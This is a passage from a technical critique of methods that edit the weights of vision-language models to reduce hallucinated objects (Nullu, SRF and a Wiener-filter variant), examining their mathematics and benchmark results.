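SRF, which Ali and colleagues published in 2025, is the soft filter with gains 1/(1 + αλ_j) described earlier. It starts from the same differences d as Nullu, takes the eigenvectors of Σ_H as its modes, and changes the feed-forward output weights in layers 16 to 32. Ali and colleagues use about 3,000 LURE pairs per model, according to their 2026 paper. Because a hidden state has 4,096 modes and there are only about 3,000 pairs, at least a thousand modes have an eigenvalue of zero and pass through unchanged, however large α is.

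Unlike Yang and colleagues, they describe the hallucinated captions as written by the model and the truthful ones as verified by people. If that is right, the two captions in a pair may differ in style and length as well as in their objects, and Σ_H will reflect all these differences. If instead GPT-3.5 only swapped objects, the pairs are much better matched.

In all three models, a few eigenvalues of Σ_H are far larger than the rest. Ali and colleagues argue that hallucination must therefore occupy a small, structured part of the space, since random noise would make the eigenvalues roughly equal. This doesn't follow, because if hidden states in general vary more along some directions than others, the differences between any two sets of captions will also have a few large eigenvalues. Their 2026 paper compares these results with those for randomly matched captions, whose differences are less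 concentrated, but pairs of truthful captions for the same image would be a more relevant control.

To set α, Ali and colleagues decide how much of the largest mode to keep. If its gain should be η, then

α = (1 − η) / (η λ_1)

They set η = 0.1, so αλ_1 = 9 and the gain on the first mode is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A mode whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of λ_1 has αλ_j = 0.09 and a gain of 0.92. Most modes have much smaller eigenvalues still, so the filter barely changes them.

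### Results on captions

Both groups tested the same three models on 500 MSCOCO images, repeated the test three times and limited captions to 64 tokens. The models connect images to text in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 passes the image vectors straight to the language model, MiniGPT-4 first compresses them into a smaller set, and mPLUG-Owl2's network has separate components for images and text.

The decoding method also affects the score. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, while beam search keeps several candidate captions (three in these tests) and returns the most likely one. Yang and colleagues used beam search with Nullu on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so the table compares their results with beam search on the unedited model. All figures are CHAIR_S scores, where lower is better.

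| Tested by | Decoding | Filter | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | beam (greedy for mPLUG-Owl2) | none | 19.50 | 30.10 | 22.90 |
| | | Nullu | 15.20 | 21.40 | 15.60 |
| Ali and colleagues | greedy | none | 19.46 | 28.06 | 20.60 |
| | | Nullu | 19.99 | 25.66 | 16.39 |
| | | SRF | 15.46 | 17.80 | 15.40 |
| Ali and colleagues | beam | none | 18.26 | 25.26 | 18.53 |
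| | | Nullu | 18.80 | 22.66 | 17.06 |
| | | SRF | 14.73 | 16.46 | 15.40 |

SRF had the lowest score on every model in the tests by Ali and colleagues. Under greedy decoding, it beat Nullu by 7.9 points on MiniGPT-4 and 4.5 points on LLaVA-1.5, but by only 1.0 point on mPLUG-Owl2, about the same as the spread between repeated runs.

SRF's lead over Nullu on LLaVA-1.5 depends on whose Nullu result one accepts. Yang and colleagues reduced CHAIR_S by 4.3 points with Nullu, but Ali and colleagues found that it made the model slightly worse, even though they tried several configurations and reported the best. They found the same in 2026, when the unedited model scored 18.87 and Nullu scored 19.00 under greedy decoding. Both of these later results come from the group that developed SRF. If the original figure of 15.20 is right, Nullu is about level with SRF, which scored 14.73 under beam search.

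Scores from different papers are hard to combine because the baselines vary. With greedy decoding and no filter, MiniGPT-4 scored 32.40 in the paper by Yang and colleagues, 28.06 in the 2025 paper by Ali and colleagues and 21.20 in their 2026 paper. This range of 11 points is larger than the effect of either filter. Part of it may come from the language model inside MiniGPT-4. Yang and colleagues report using Llama 2, while Ali and colleagues report using the original LLaMA.

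It is also unclear how much of SRF's improvement comes from less detailed captions. Ali and colleagues report neither the length of the filtered captions nor the number of objects in them. Under greedy decoding, CHAIR_S fell by 21% on LLaVA-1.5, 37% on MiniGPT-4 and 25% on mPLUG-Owl2, but CHAIR_I fell by only 13%, 22% and 20%. Mentioning fewer objects would tend to produce this difference, but it could also occur if the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer captions.

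Some evidence, however, suggests that the filters do more than shorten descriptions. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 images with detailed questions, Ali and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail, ignoring invented details. SRF raised MiniGPT-4's rating for detail from 3.58 to 4.82 and for accuracy from 4.35 to 4.95, while Nullu reached 4.13 and 4.73. On mPLUG-Owl2, the two filters had nearly equal ratings for detail, at 4.71 and 4.66. Answers could run to 1,024 tokens, so a filter that only shortened descriptions would probably have lowered the ratings for detail. But 24 images are too few to show which filter is better.

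### Results on questions

The gains are smaller on POPE, where they are nearly the same across filters for LLaVA-1.5. The table lists the F1 scores that Ali and colleagues report.

| Model | Absent objects | No filter | Nullu | SRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | random | 88.57 | 88.80 | 89.01 |
| | popular | 84.64 | 85.79 | 85.80 |
| | adversarial | 77.19 | 77.62 | 77.52 |
| MiniGPT-4 | random | 67.69 | 69.70 | 69.81 |
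| | popular | 66.12 | 67.25 | 67.33 |
| | adversarial | 66.03 | 66.73 | 67.01 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | random | 84.44 | 85.49 | 87.56 |
| | popular | 76.66 | 77.88 | 81.56 |
| | adversarial | 73.50 | 74.64 | 76.98 |

Nullu is ahead by a tenth of a point on the adversarial questions for LLaVA-1.5, the only cell where SRF does not lead. SRF has the higher accuracy there, at 75.53% against 75.20% for Nullu. Ali and colleagues describe the test as 500 images with ten questions each, but 26 of their 27 accuracy figures are exact fractions of 1,500, which suggests 1,500 questions per version. If so, SRF answered five more questions correctly than Nullu. Even this lead is uncertain, because SRF's printed scores are inconsistent. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, its precision of 71.21% and F1 of 77.52 imply an accuracy of 75.33%, which would reduce the lead to two questions.

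A difference of two to five questions does not show which filter is better, because the standard test has more labelling errors than that. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked all 500 of its images by hand and found that 9.3% of the objects labelled as present were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the adversarial objects labelled as absent, 2.2% were present and 7.3% were ambiguous. Correcting the labels moved some of the models with the best F1 scores to the bottom of the ranking.

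The results for MiniGPT-4 are not very informative either. Its scores are close to the 66.7 of a model that always says "yes". Judging by these scores, it said "yes" to about 97% of the adversarial questions without a filter and 95% with SRF. Yang and colleagues got a much larger effect on this model with Nullu, which raised accuracy on the adversarial questions from 55.2% to 66.7% but lowered recall from 97.1% to 78.5%. The edited model said "no" more often, which corrected many false answers but also made it miss more objects that were there.

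SRF clearly outperforms Nullu only on mPLUG-Owl2. That model's accuracy on the adversarial questions was 66.73% without a filter, 69.33% with Nullu and 73.80% with SRF. It answered 67 more of the 1,500 questions correctly with SRF than with Nullu, a far larger difference than on the other models.

A-OKVQA is a broader test, with about 25,000 questions that require common sense or outside knowledge as well as looking at the image. Ali and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 answer with a single token, and its accuracy was 72.49% without a filter, 75.02% with Nullu and 75.46% with SRF. Nearly all their figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,145. If that was the number of questions, the model answered 830 correctly without a filter, 859 with Nullu and 864 with SRF. Both filters help on this test, but a difference of five questions is too small to show that damping is better than deletion.

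Nullu gained 2.5 points over the unedited model, even though deletion should hurt performance on questions like these, which require the model's general knowledge. Ali and colleagues, by contrast, write that hard projection discards useful directions and degrades performance.

Yang and colleagues also found no loss of general ability. On MME, a set of 14 visual and reasoning tasks, Nullu raised LLaVA-1.5's total perception score from 1,246 to 1,331. More than half of the gain came from reading text in images, where the score rose from 76 to 122. This increase may be partly due to a low baseline score, since Ali and colleagues measured 132 for the unedited model on the same task in 2026.

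### The same directions under two names

Ali and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring SRF. They call singular value decomposition of the differences a "first-order" method and argue that the covariance contains additional, "second-order" structure. But the two contain the same directions. Since the rows of E are the differences d,

E^T E = the sum of d d^T over all pairs = N Σ_H

Substituting E = U S V^T gives E^T E = V S² V^T, and therefore

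Σ_H = V (S²/N) V^T

The right singular vectors of E are the eigenvectors of Σ_H, and each eigenvalue is λ_j = σ_j²/N, where σ_j is the singular value. In the earlier example, both calibration pairs gave d = (2.4, 1.8). The matrix E then has one singular value above zero, √18 = 4.24, with the direction (0.8, 0.6), and 18/2 gives the eigenvalue 9 as before. (Directions with exactly equal eigenvalues are not unique, but this affects both calculations in the same way.)

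Nullu and SRF would therefore find identical modes if they used the same captions and layers. They differ only in the gains.

Ali and colleagues tested a version of SRF that uses singular value decomposition. It scored 75.28% on A-OKVQA, compared with 75.46% for the standard version, a difference of two questions. They take this gap as evidence that the covariance is essential, but both versions use the same directions, so any real difference must come from how the variant set its gains. For example, replacing λ_j with σ_j in the formula would change the gain in the toy case from 0.1 to 0.19.

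Both methods leave the average difference in the data, so the first mode could be little more than an ordinary steering vector. Ali and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average difference from the hidden states, with no filter, and accuracy on A-OKVQA rose only from 72.49% to 72.75%. This suggests that the other modes matter, but it isn't conclusive, because subtracting a fixed vector is a different operation from removing the component along it. Yang and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5 also support this view. Nullu had a CHAIR_S of 20.2 when removing two directions, no better than the unedited model, and 15.2 when removing four. If the average difference accounted for most of the effect, removing one or two directions should have been enough.

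With 8 directions the score rose to 17.8, and with 16 it was 17.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination subspace has a low dimension. Deleting more directions does remove more useful content, but the score fell, rose and fell again as k increased, which looks partly like noise. They also chose the best k on the same benchmark they used for the headline result.

A controlled test of hard against soft filtering would keep the calibration pairs, layers and decoding fixed and change only the gains, with the strength of each filter tuned on separate images. None of the comparisons between Nullu and SRF does this. Their results show that a soft filter can do at least as well as a hard one on these models, and sometimes much better, but they don't show that its smoothness is the reason.

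### How strong is the filter?

Ali and colleagues describe η as the fraction of variance that the filter retains in the largest mode. It is the fraction of amplitude. Variance depends on the square of the coefficient, so a gain of 0.1 retains 0.1² = 0.01 of the variance. Their own formula for the covariance after filtering contains this square:

filtered variance of mode j = λ_j / (1 + αλ_j)²

Retaining a tenth of the variance requires a gain of √0.1 = 0.32, which means αλ_1 = 2.16 instead of 9. The rule's α is therefore about four times larger than its description implies.

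The same formula undermines the claim that SRF evens out the variance across modes. The remaining variance is highest for modes with αλ_j = 1 and falls for larger ones. Under the stated rule, the first mode ends with a variance of 0.01λ_1. A mode that starts with a ninth of the first mode's variance has a gain of 0.5 and ends with 0.25 × λ_1/9 = 0.028λ_1, nearly three times as much as the first. SRF therefore leaves the largest modes with less variance than some that started much smaller. Such strong suppression may be desirable if the largest modes do carry hallucination, but it is closer to deletion than the word "soft" suggests.

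The values of α in the experiments do not follow the rule. Ali and colleagues used α = 70 for CHAIR and LLaVA-Bench and α = 6 for POPE and A-OKVQA. The rule depends only on λ_1, which comes from the calibration captions, so α should not change with the benchmark. It should change between models and layers, but the 2025 paper uses the same two values for all of them. The two values produce very different filters. If α = 70 gives the intended gain of 0.1 on some mode, α = 6 gives that mode a gain of 0.56. If α = 6 gives 0.1, α = 70 gives less than 0.01.

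Ali and colleagues state that they did not choose α by benchmark results, but they do not explain why it differs between benchmarks. They show that the exact value matters little for captions. On 100 images with LLaVA-1.5, every α they tried between 1 and 100 improved on the unedited model, and many of the higher values did about equally well. They report no similar test for POPE or A-OKVQA.

Merging the filter into the weights fixes α. A user who wants fewer invented objects in captions and better answers to questions needs one model that does both, but the published SRF results for these tasks come from two models with different values of α. Nullu has a milder version of this problem on mPLUG-Owl2, where k also differs between CHAIR and POPE. Ali and colleagues (2026) used a fairer procedure, choosing each model's settings on 100 separate images and keeping them for CHAIR, POPE and MME.

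### Which layers to edit

Ali and colleagues edit layers 16 to 32 because they expect hallucination to arise in the layers that process meaning. They tested other ranges with LLaVA-1.5 on A-OKVQA, always with α = 6. The last column is based on an assumed total of 1,145 questions.

| Layers edited | Accuracy | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.49 | – |
| 8–16 | 72.84 | 4 |
| 8–24 | 72.66 | 2 |
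| 16–24 | 72.58 | 1 |
| 24–32 | 72.49 | 0 |
| 16–32 | 75.46 | 34 |

Ali and colleagues report consistent improvements from the middle and later layers and little effect from earlier ones, but the table does not support this. Only editing layers 16 to 32 together makes a difference. All four partial ranges score within four questions of the unedited model, and the best result apart from the full range comes from layers 8 to 16.

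The effects of filtering the two halves may interact. If only layers 16 to 24 are filtered, later layers can add the unwanted component again, and if only layers 24 to 32 are filtered, whatever the earlier layers added is still there. Also, a small shift in the scores doesn't change the answer until a different option scores highest.

But neither explanation fits the numbers well. A smaller edit should be enough to change the answers to some questions, so half the range should produce some of the gain. Instead, the two halves produced one and zero extra answers, while the full range produced 34. For that to happen, nearly all the affected questions would have to need both halves, or gains and losses would have to cancel almost exactly in each half. A difference in settings between the runs could also produce this pattern. Repeating the test with ranges such as 20–32 and 16–28 would show whether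 the gain grows gradually or appears all at once.

Results on captions are quite different. Using Nullu on LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues obtained a CHAIR_S of 15.2 by editing layers 16 to 32, 16.2 with layers 24 to 32, and 16.4 with layers 31 and 32 alone, so the last two layers produced most of the effect. Ali and colleagues (2026) tested SRF's successor on MiniGPT-4, where CHAIR_S fell from 23.0 to 14.0 with layers 14 to 24 and to 13.0 with layers 24 to 32, so either range was enough on its own. These tests used different filters and models from the A-OKVQA test, and an edit can act on many tokens in a caption but only one in an A-OKVQA answer.

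*HIME* (2026) criticises Nullu for applying the same edit to every layer, and instead weights the edit by how sensitive each layer is to hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) goes further and edits only the weights most aligned with the hallucination directions. Both aim to disturb the model less. But if the A-OKVQA result is right, a method that ranks layers by their individual effect could discard layers that work only in combination.

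## Weighing noise against signal: the Wiener filter

SRF weakens a mode based only on how much hidden states vary along it when a caption contains invented objects. If two modes each have a hallucination variance of 1, SRF gives them the same gain, even if truthful captions have a variance of 100 along the first and 0.1 along the second. In that case, the first mode mostly distinguishes truthful captions from one another, while the second mostly separates hallucinated captions from truthful ones. In August 2026, Ali and colleagues published a successor that uses both variances. It adapts the Wiener filter, which engineers and astronomers have long used to recover a signal from noisy data.

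### The best gain for one mode

Take one coefficient h of a hidden state and suppose that it is the sum of a truthful part s and a distortion n:

h = s + n

The filter sees only h, and estimates s as g h for some gain g. If s and n both average zero, are uncorrelated and have variances τ² and λ, the average squared error of this estimate is

(1 − g)² τ² + g² λ

The first term is the truthful content that the filter loses and the second is the distortion that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best compromise:

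g = τ² / (τ² + λ) = 1 / (1 + ν), where ν = λ / τ²

Here ν is the distortion-to-signal ratio. For the two modes above it is 0.01 and 10, so the gains are 0.99 and 0.09.

For a whole hidden state, the gain becomes a matrix A and the variances become covariance matrices. The best A satisfies

A × (covariance of h) = (covariance between s and h)

If truth and distortion are uncorrelated, the covariance of h is Σ_T + Σ_H and the covariance between s and h is just Σ_T. The solution is the Wiener operator:

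A = Σ_T (Σ_T + Σ_H)⁻¹

Huffenberger (2017), in *Preconditioner-free Wiener filtering with a dense noise matrix*, uses the same formula to clean maps of the cosmic microwave background and notes that no other linear estimate has a smaller mean squared error. Ali and colleagues compute Σ_T from the hidden states of the truthful captions and Σ_H from the same differences d as in SRF.

Xenos and colleagues, whose filter cleans a steering vector, subtract the unwanted variance from the wanted variance instead of dividing one by the other. This favours directions with a lot of wanted content. A direction with a wanted variance of 100 and an unwanted variance of 90 scores 10, ahead of a direction with variances of 5 and 0.1, which scores 4.9. The Wiener filter gives the second direction the higher gain, 0.98 against 0.53, because division favours directions with little unwanted variance relative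 to the wanted variance.

Both approaches treat a direction's variance as a measure of its usefulness, which it may not be. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) points out that high variance does not necessarily mean high or low influence on the output. In its experiments, trained steering vectors had only 1% to 2% of their energy in the top 10% of directions by variance, where random vectors would have 10%. A mode with a small τ² could therefore still strongly affect what the model writes, and the Wiener gain would suppress it.

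### One gain per mode

The full operator A can mix modes, so it can't be reduced to one gain per mode. Ali and colleagues replace it with a simpler filter that uses the eigenvectors q_j of Σ_H as modes. They measure the truthful variance along each mode, τ_j² = q_j^T Σ_T q_j, and give the mode a gain of 1/(1 + ν_j). This filter equals A only if Σ_T and Σ_H have the same eigenvectors. Huffenberger describes the same difficulty in astronomy, where the signal is simple in one set of coordinates and the noise is simple in another.

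Using a separate gain for each mode can make the estimate much less accurate. Suppose the truthful coefficients along two modes each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and distortion with variance 0.5 affects only the first mode. Separate gains estimate the first coefficient as 0.67 h_1, with a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.5 without a filter. The full operator estimates it as 0.28 h_1 + 0.65 h_2, with an error of 0.14, because it draws mostly on the undistorted second mode, which separate gains cannot use to estimate the first.

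Applying a separate gain to each mode reproduces the Wiener filter exactly if the modes come from the generalised eigenvalue problem Σ_H v = ν Σ_T v. These directions diagonalise both matrices and are usually not orthogonal. The paper's introduction describes this procedure, but its algorithm uses only the eigenvectors of Σ_H.

One measurement in the paper suggests that the full operator differs greatly from the filter that Ali and colleagues apply. On Gemma3-4B, they report a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 155.9 for the full operator. A filter whose gains are at most 1 has a norm of at most √d, or 64 for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If the reported figure refers to a single layer, the full operator strongly amplifies some inputs, which the applied filter never does.

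### An exponent of 60

Ali and colleagues then raise every gain to a power p, which they call α:

g_j = (1 + ν_j)^(−p)

The Wiener filter has p = 1. Tuning on separate images gave p = 10 for MiniGPT-4, 20 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 60 for LLaVA-1.5, so the gains are very different from the optimal ones.

| Distortion-to-signal ratio ν | p = 1 | p = 10 | p = 20 | p = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.942 |
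| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.820 | 0.550 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.386 | 0.149 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At p = 60, a mode with ten times as much truthful variance as distortion keeps only 0.3% of its amplitude, so it is effectively deleted. With τ² = 1 and λ = 0.1, the error formula gives a mean squared error of 0.10 with no filter, 0.09 with the optimal gain and 0.99 with p = 60. Ali and colleagues derive their filter from this same error criterion, yet by that criterion their version for LLaVA-1.5, which uses p = 60, is ten times worse on this mode than no filter. The same problem affects all three models, because for p = 10 or more the filter does worse than no filter on practically every mode where distortion varies less than truth.

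Ali and colleagues call p a sharpness exponent, but it mostly moves the cutoff. Raising p from 1 to 60 lowers the ν at which the gain is one half from 1 to 0.012. The transition becomes only somewhat steeper, with the gain falling from 0.9 to 0.1 over an 81-fold increase in ν when p = 1 and a 22-fold increase when p = 60. Raising p beyond 60 does not make it noticeably steeper.

Speech engineers know this problem well. An exponent on the Wiener filter dates from 1979, and Chiea, Costa and Barrault (2018), in *New insights on the optimality of parameterized wiener filters*, describe it as an ad hoc device with no general theory of when it is optimal. They searched exponents from 0.2 to 40, together with a second parameter, for the settings that made noisy speech clearest or most pleasant. The best exponents were between 0.53 and 1.25. Hard filters, which keep or delete each frequency at each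 moment, did worse than soft ones throughout. Chiea and colleagues also derive a formula that controls the cutoff and the steepness separately. In the notation used here it is

g = 1 / (1 + (μν)^γ)

where μ moves the cutoff and γ sets the steepness. It equals the Wiener filter when both are 1 and approaches a hard filter as γ grows.

A vision-language model might need a stronger filter than the theory recommends, for two reasons. The merged filter does not filter what the attention blocks and earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Averaging over a caption's tokens also weakens the measured distortion. If only two tokens in fifty name an invented object, averaging reduces the difference by a factor of 25 and its variance by a factor of 625, so λ_j may greatly understate the distortion at those two tokens. But the natural correction for this would be to multiply ν, not to raise the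 gain to a power. Multiplying ν by 60 gives gains of 0.63 at ν = 0.01 and 0.14 at ν = 0.1, whereas an exponent of 60 gives 0.55 and 0.003.

The results also depend little on the exact gains. On 100 images with LLaVA-1.5, Ali and colleagues found that values of p from 10 to 80 worked well, even though the gain at ν = 0.1 falls from 0.39 to 0.0005 over that range. This suggests that the benefit comes from weakening roughly the right modes, and that carefully balancing signal against noise contributes little.

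### Are truth and distortion uncorrelated?

The formula for the gain requires that the distortion n does not depend on the truthful state s. There is reason to doubt this because models tend to invent common objects. Hallucinated captions may therefore resemble one another more than truthful captions do. The difference d would then partly cancel whatever is unusual about each image, which would make d negatively correlated with s.

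Ali and colleagues give the exact estimator for the correlated case. For one mode with covariance c between s and n, it is

g = (τ² + c) / (τ² + λ + 2c)

They argue that c is close to zero and test this on Gemma3-4B. If truth and distortion are uncorrelated, the covariance of the hallucinated states should equal Σ_T + Σ_H, and they found a discrepancy of 9.9%. This is relative to the total covariance, most of which may be truthful, so the discrepancy could still be large compared with the distortion. For example, a mode with τ² = 1, λ = 0.05 and c = −0.05 has a similar discrepancy of 10.5%, but its exact gain is 1, so the filter should leave it unchanged. The uncorrelated formula gives a gain of 0.95, which falls to 0.05 with p = 60.

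As a control, they shuffled the truthful captions so that each hallucinated caption was paired with one from a different image. The discrepancy rose to 141%, which they take as evidence that the filter depends on properly matched pairs. But shuffling makes a large discrepancy inevitable. When the captions are unrelated, subtracting the truthful state from the hallucinated one puts the whole truthful state into d with a minus sign, so the distortion and the truthful state are strongly correlated whatever the captions contain.

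In the same table, the normalised cross-covariance is 0 for both the matched and the shuffled pairs. It should be around 0.7 for the shuffled pairs if the two kinds of caption vary equally, so that zero cannot be right. The zero for the matched pairs, which was the most direct test of the assumption, is therefore doubtful too.

### Averages that the filter should leave alone

The derivation also assumes that s and n average zero. Ali and colleagues subtract the averages in their derivation to meet this condition, but Σ_H still includes the average difference. This constant shift inflates λ_j and lowers the gain, so the filter removes truthful variation to reduce an error that subtracting the shift would have removed without that loss.

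A larger problem is that the merged filter multiplies the layer's whole output, including its average. A proper Wiener estimate subtracts the average, filters the remainder and adds the truthful average back. Suppose the truthful coefficients on a mode average 10, with τ² = 1 and λ = 0.1. The proper estimate keeps that average, but the merged filter lowers it to 9.1 with p = 1 and to 0.03 with p = 60. Adding one constant vector to each edited block's output would correct this with almost no extra computation.

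### Three thousand pairs and two covariances

The calibration set has about 3,000 pairs, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which uses a related formula for steering, warns that a covariance matrix may have no inverse when there are fewer samples than dimensions. Separate gains need no inverse, but they still depend on variances that are hard to estimate from so few samples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the nonzero eigenvalues estimated from 3,000 samples would range from about 0.03 to 4.7.

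Real differences are much more concentrated. On Gemma3-4B, the leading 16 modes contain 94.8% of their energy, so the data probably determine those modes fairly well. The remaining modes hardly matter in SRF, because their eigenvalues are tiny and their gains are close to 1, but they can matter in the Wiener filter, where a tiny λ_j divided by an equally tiny τ_j² can be large. A high exponent also magnifies errors in the ratio. With p = 60, estimating ν as 0.02 when it is really 0.01 lowers the gain from 0.55 to 0.30. Ali and colleagues plot the eigenvalues λ_j but not the ratios ν_j, so it is unclear how many modes their filter effectively deletes. They also don't use any of the standard corrections for noisy covariance estimates.

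They do offer a lemma to show that the filter is stable. By this lemma, for a suitable function g, a small error in a symmetric matrix C causes only a proportionally small error in g(C). Here g(C) is the matrix with the same eigenvectors as C and with g applied to its eigenvalues. The lemma is true and covers SRF, whose gains depend only on the eigenvalues of Σ_H, but it does not cover the Wiener filter, because that filter's gains also depend on Σ_T.

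Filtering with a separate gain for each mode can be unstable. Suppose Σ_H has two almost equal eigenvalues of about 1, and the truthful variances along the two modes are 10 and 0.1, with no correlation between them. With p = 1, the gains are 0.91 and 0.09. Because the eigenvalues are so close, a tiny error in Σ_H can rotate the two modes by 45 degrees. The truthful variance along each mode is then 5.05, and both gains become 0.83. The direction that had a gain of 0.09 now has a gain of 0.83. The full operator Σ_T(Σ_T + Σ_H)⁻¹ does not jump like this, so the instability comes from the switch to separate gains. It is most likely to arise among the many small modes, whose eigenvalues lie close together.

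### Captions, and the missing comparison with SRF

The filter reduces object hallucination, whatever the weaknesses of its theory. Ali and colleagues evaluated it with the same kind of CHAIR test as SRF, using beam search. The table compares its CHAIR_S scores with those they published for SRF in 2025.

| Paper | Filter | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | none | 18.26 | 25.26 | 18.53 |
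| | SRF | 14.73 | 16.46 | 15.40 |
| | *reduction* | *19%* | *35%* | *17%* |
| 2026 | none | 17.40 | 21.47 | 19.60 |
| | Wiener | 14.93 | 16.87 | 15.40 |
| | *reduction* | *14%* | *21%* | *21%* |

The Wiener filter is no better than SRF by this measure. SRF has slightly lower scores on two models and the same score on the third, and it achieved the larger reduction relative to the unedited models on two of the three. On CHAIR_I, the Wiener filter achieved the larger reduction on two of the three models. It lowered the score by 16% to 17% on every model, while SRF lowered it by 12%, 22% and 10%. The baselines differ too much between the papers for either comparison to show which filter is better, and the 2026 paper has no results for SRF on the same images.

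The Wiener filter had the lowest score in the 2026 comparison. Its closest rival was HALC, which compares different views of the image while the model generates text and scored 16.13, 17.67 and 17.27. The filter's scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than HALC's, but these gaps are smaller than the spread between the filter's own runs, which was 1.9 to 2.8 points. On LLaVA-1.5, even the filter's 2.5-point improvement over the unedited model is slightly smaller than the spread. If the two methods tied, the filter would still be preferable because, unlike HALC, it doesn't slow generation.

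BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with human-written captions, fell slightly on all three models. The largest drop was on mPLUG-Owl2, from 0.154 to 0.142.

On POPE's yes-or-no questions, part of the apparent gain comes from the decoding method. On the adversarial questions, mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy was 68.3% without a filter, 69.7% with the Wiener filter, and 76.0% with both the filter and beam search. The comparison omits the unedited model with beam search, so it is unclear how much of the further increase is due to the filter. On ten tasks from MME, the filter raised LLaVA-1.5's average score from 147.0 to 148.5. Its counting score rose by 10 points and its colour recognition score fell by 5.

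### Simpler edits as controls

Two controls on MiniGPT-4 test whether a cruder edit would work as well as the Wiener filter. Subtracting the average difference from the feed-forward output lowered CHAIR_S from 23 to 22, and shrinking the output equally in every direction raised it to 24. The Wiener filter lowered it to 13. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that the test used 100 images. If so, each control changed the result by one caption and the filter changed it by ten.

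These controls make it unlikely that the filter works only by removing a constant shift or by weakening the feed-forward blocks in general. The second control would be more convincing if Ali and colleagues had reported how much they shrank the output, because a slight uniform shrinkage is a weaker intervention than a filter that nearly deletes some modes. A closer control would keep the same gains but assign them to the modes at random.

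Neither control tests the paper's main idea, that the truthful variance should influence the gain. A test would compare gains based on ν_j with gains based on λ_j alone, in the same layers and at the same overall strength. This would also provide the comparison with SRF that the paper lacks.

### What Gemma3 stops mentioning

Multiplying objects per caption by CHAIR_I, as before with Nullu on Gemma3-4B, estimates the false mentions that remain with the Wiener filter. The last two rows are approximate because this calculation multiplies two averages.

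| Per caption | No filter | Nullu | Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 8.21 | 7.37 | 7.11 |
| Share that are false (CHAIR_I) | 8.0% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| False mentions (estimate) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Correct mentions (estimate) | 7.55 | 6.80 | 6.59 |

With the Wiener filter, the share of captions with an invented object falls from 35.7% to 26.1%, a relative drop of 27%. This headline result makes the filter look better than it is, because the model also omits about seven correct mentions for every false one it removes (about 0.96 and 0.14 per caption).

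The filter is still somewhat selective, since it removed about 21% of the false mentions and 13% of the correct ones. It removed slightly fewer correct mentions per false one than Nullu, which removed about eight. Deleting mentions at random from captions that are 92% correct would remove 11.5.

Ali and colleagues argue that the captions remain informative because the number of objects fell by only 13% and the length by only 2%, while hallucination fell much more. But the 27% drop is in the number of captions with invented objects. The estimated number of invented objects fell by 21%, and the captions that still contain any have slightly more on average, about 2.0 instead of 1.8. The length may have stayed nearly constant because the model adds accurate details that CHAIR does not count, or because it describes fewer things at greater length. The slight fall in BLEU, from 0.040 to 0.037,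 does not show which explanation is right.

### Video, dialogue and transfer

If the filter captures something general about hallucination, it should also help on tasks that don't resemble the captioning used to calibrate it. Ali and colleagues tried the image-calibrated filter for Gemma3-4B on TempCompass, a test of whether models understand the order, speed and direction of events in a video. Average scores rose from 54.2 to 58.5 on caption matching, from 14.5 to 23.4 on caption writing, from 37.1 to 38.9 on multiple-choice questions and from 18.4 to 24.0 on yes-or-no questions. Only the score on multiple-choice questions about the order of events fell, from 37.1 to 31.8.

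The yes-or-no scores are strangely low, because guessing should get about half of such questions right. Either the scoring is stricter than one point per question or the model often fails to give a usable answer. In the second case, part of the improvement could come from the model following the required format more often.

For dialogue, they used Dream, a language model that refines a whole answer over several steps instead of adding one token at a time. They tested it on FaithDial, which requires every factual claim in an answer to come from a given passage or the earlier conversation. On the full test set, an automatic classifier judged 85.9% of the unedited model's answers unfaithful, compared with 82.9% for Nullu and 75.4% for the Wiener filter. Nullu did better on one measure, word overlap with the reference, scoring 35.0 against the filter's 33.3.

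The paper's text reports a larger effect than its results table. It gives a fall from 92% to 74% on the same classifier, and from 93% to 50% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The round numbers may come from a smaller sample. Claude was also told to count broken or repetitive text as hallucination, so some of the 43-point improvement could come from better fluency. Ali and colleagues do not say which calibration pairs, layers or exponent they used for Dream.

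On Gemma3-4B, filters calibrated on either text or images also improved results on the other. A filter calibrated on HaluEval, a collection of truthful and hallucinated text, reduced CHAIR_S on image captions from 32.8 to 26.6 and CHAIR_I from 8.0 to 6.4. A filter calibrated on image captions raised accuracy on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 24.8% to 30.1%. Nullu also transferred from text to captions, lowering CHAIR_S to 28.4, but in the other direction it slightly reduced TruthfulQA accuracy, to 24.4%.

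Ali and colleagues conclude that the filter captures a bias toward hallucination common to text and images, but it may be doing something less specific, such as making the model more cautious about adding detail. The text-based filter lowered CHAIR_I by 20%, compared with 9% for the caption-based filter in the earlier Gemma3 test. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the first used layers 12 to 34 with p = 40 and the second used layers 12 to 26 with p = 10. But if the source of the calibration pairs matters so little, greater caution may be the explanation, since it would reduce caption errors whatever data the filter came from, although it would not obviously explain the gain on TruthfulQA.

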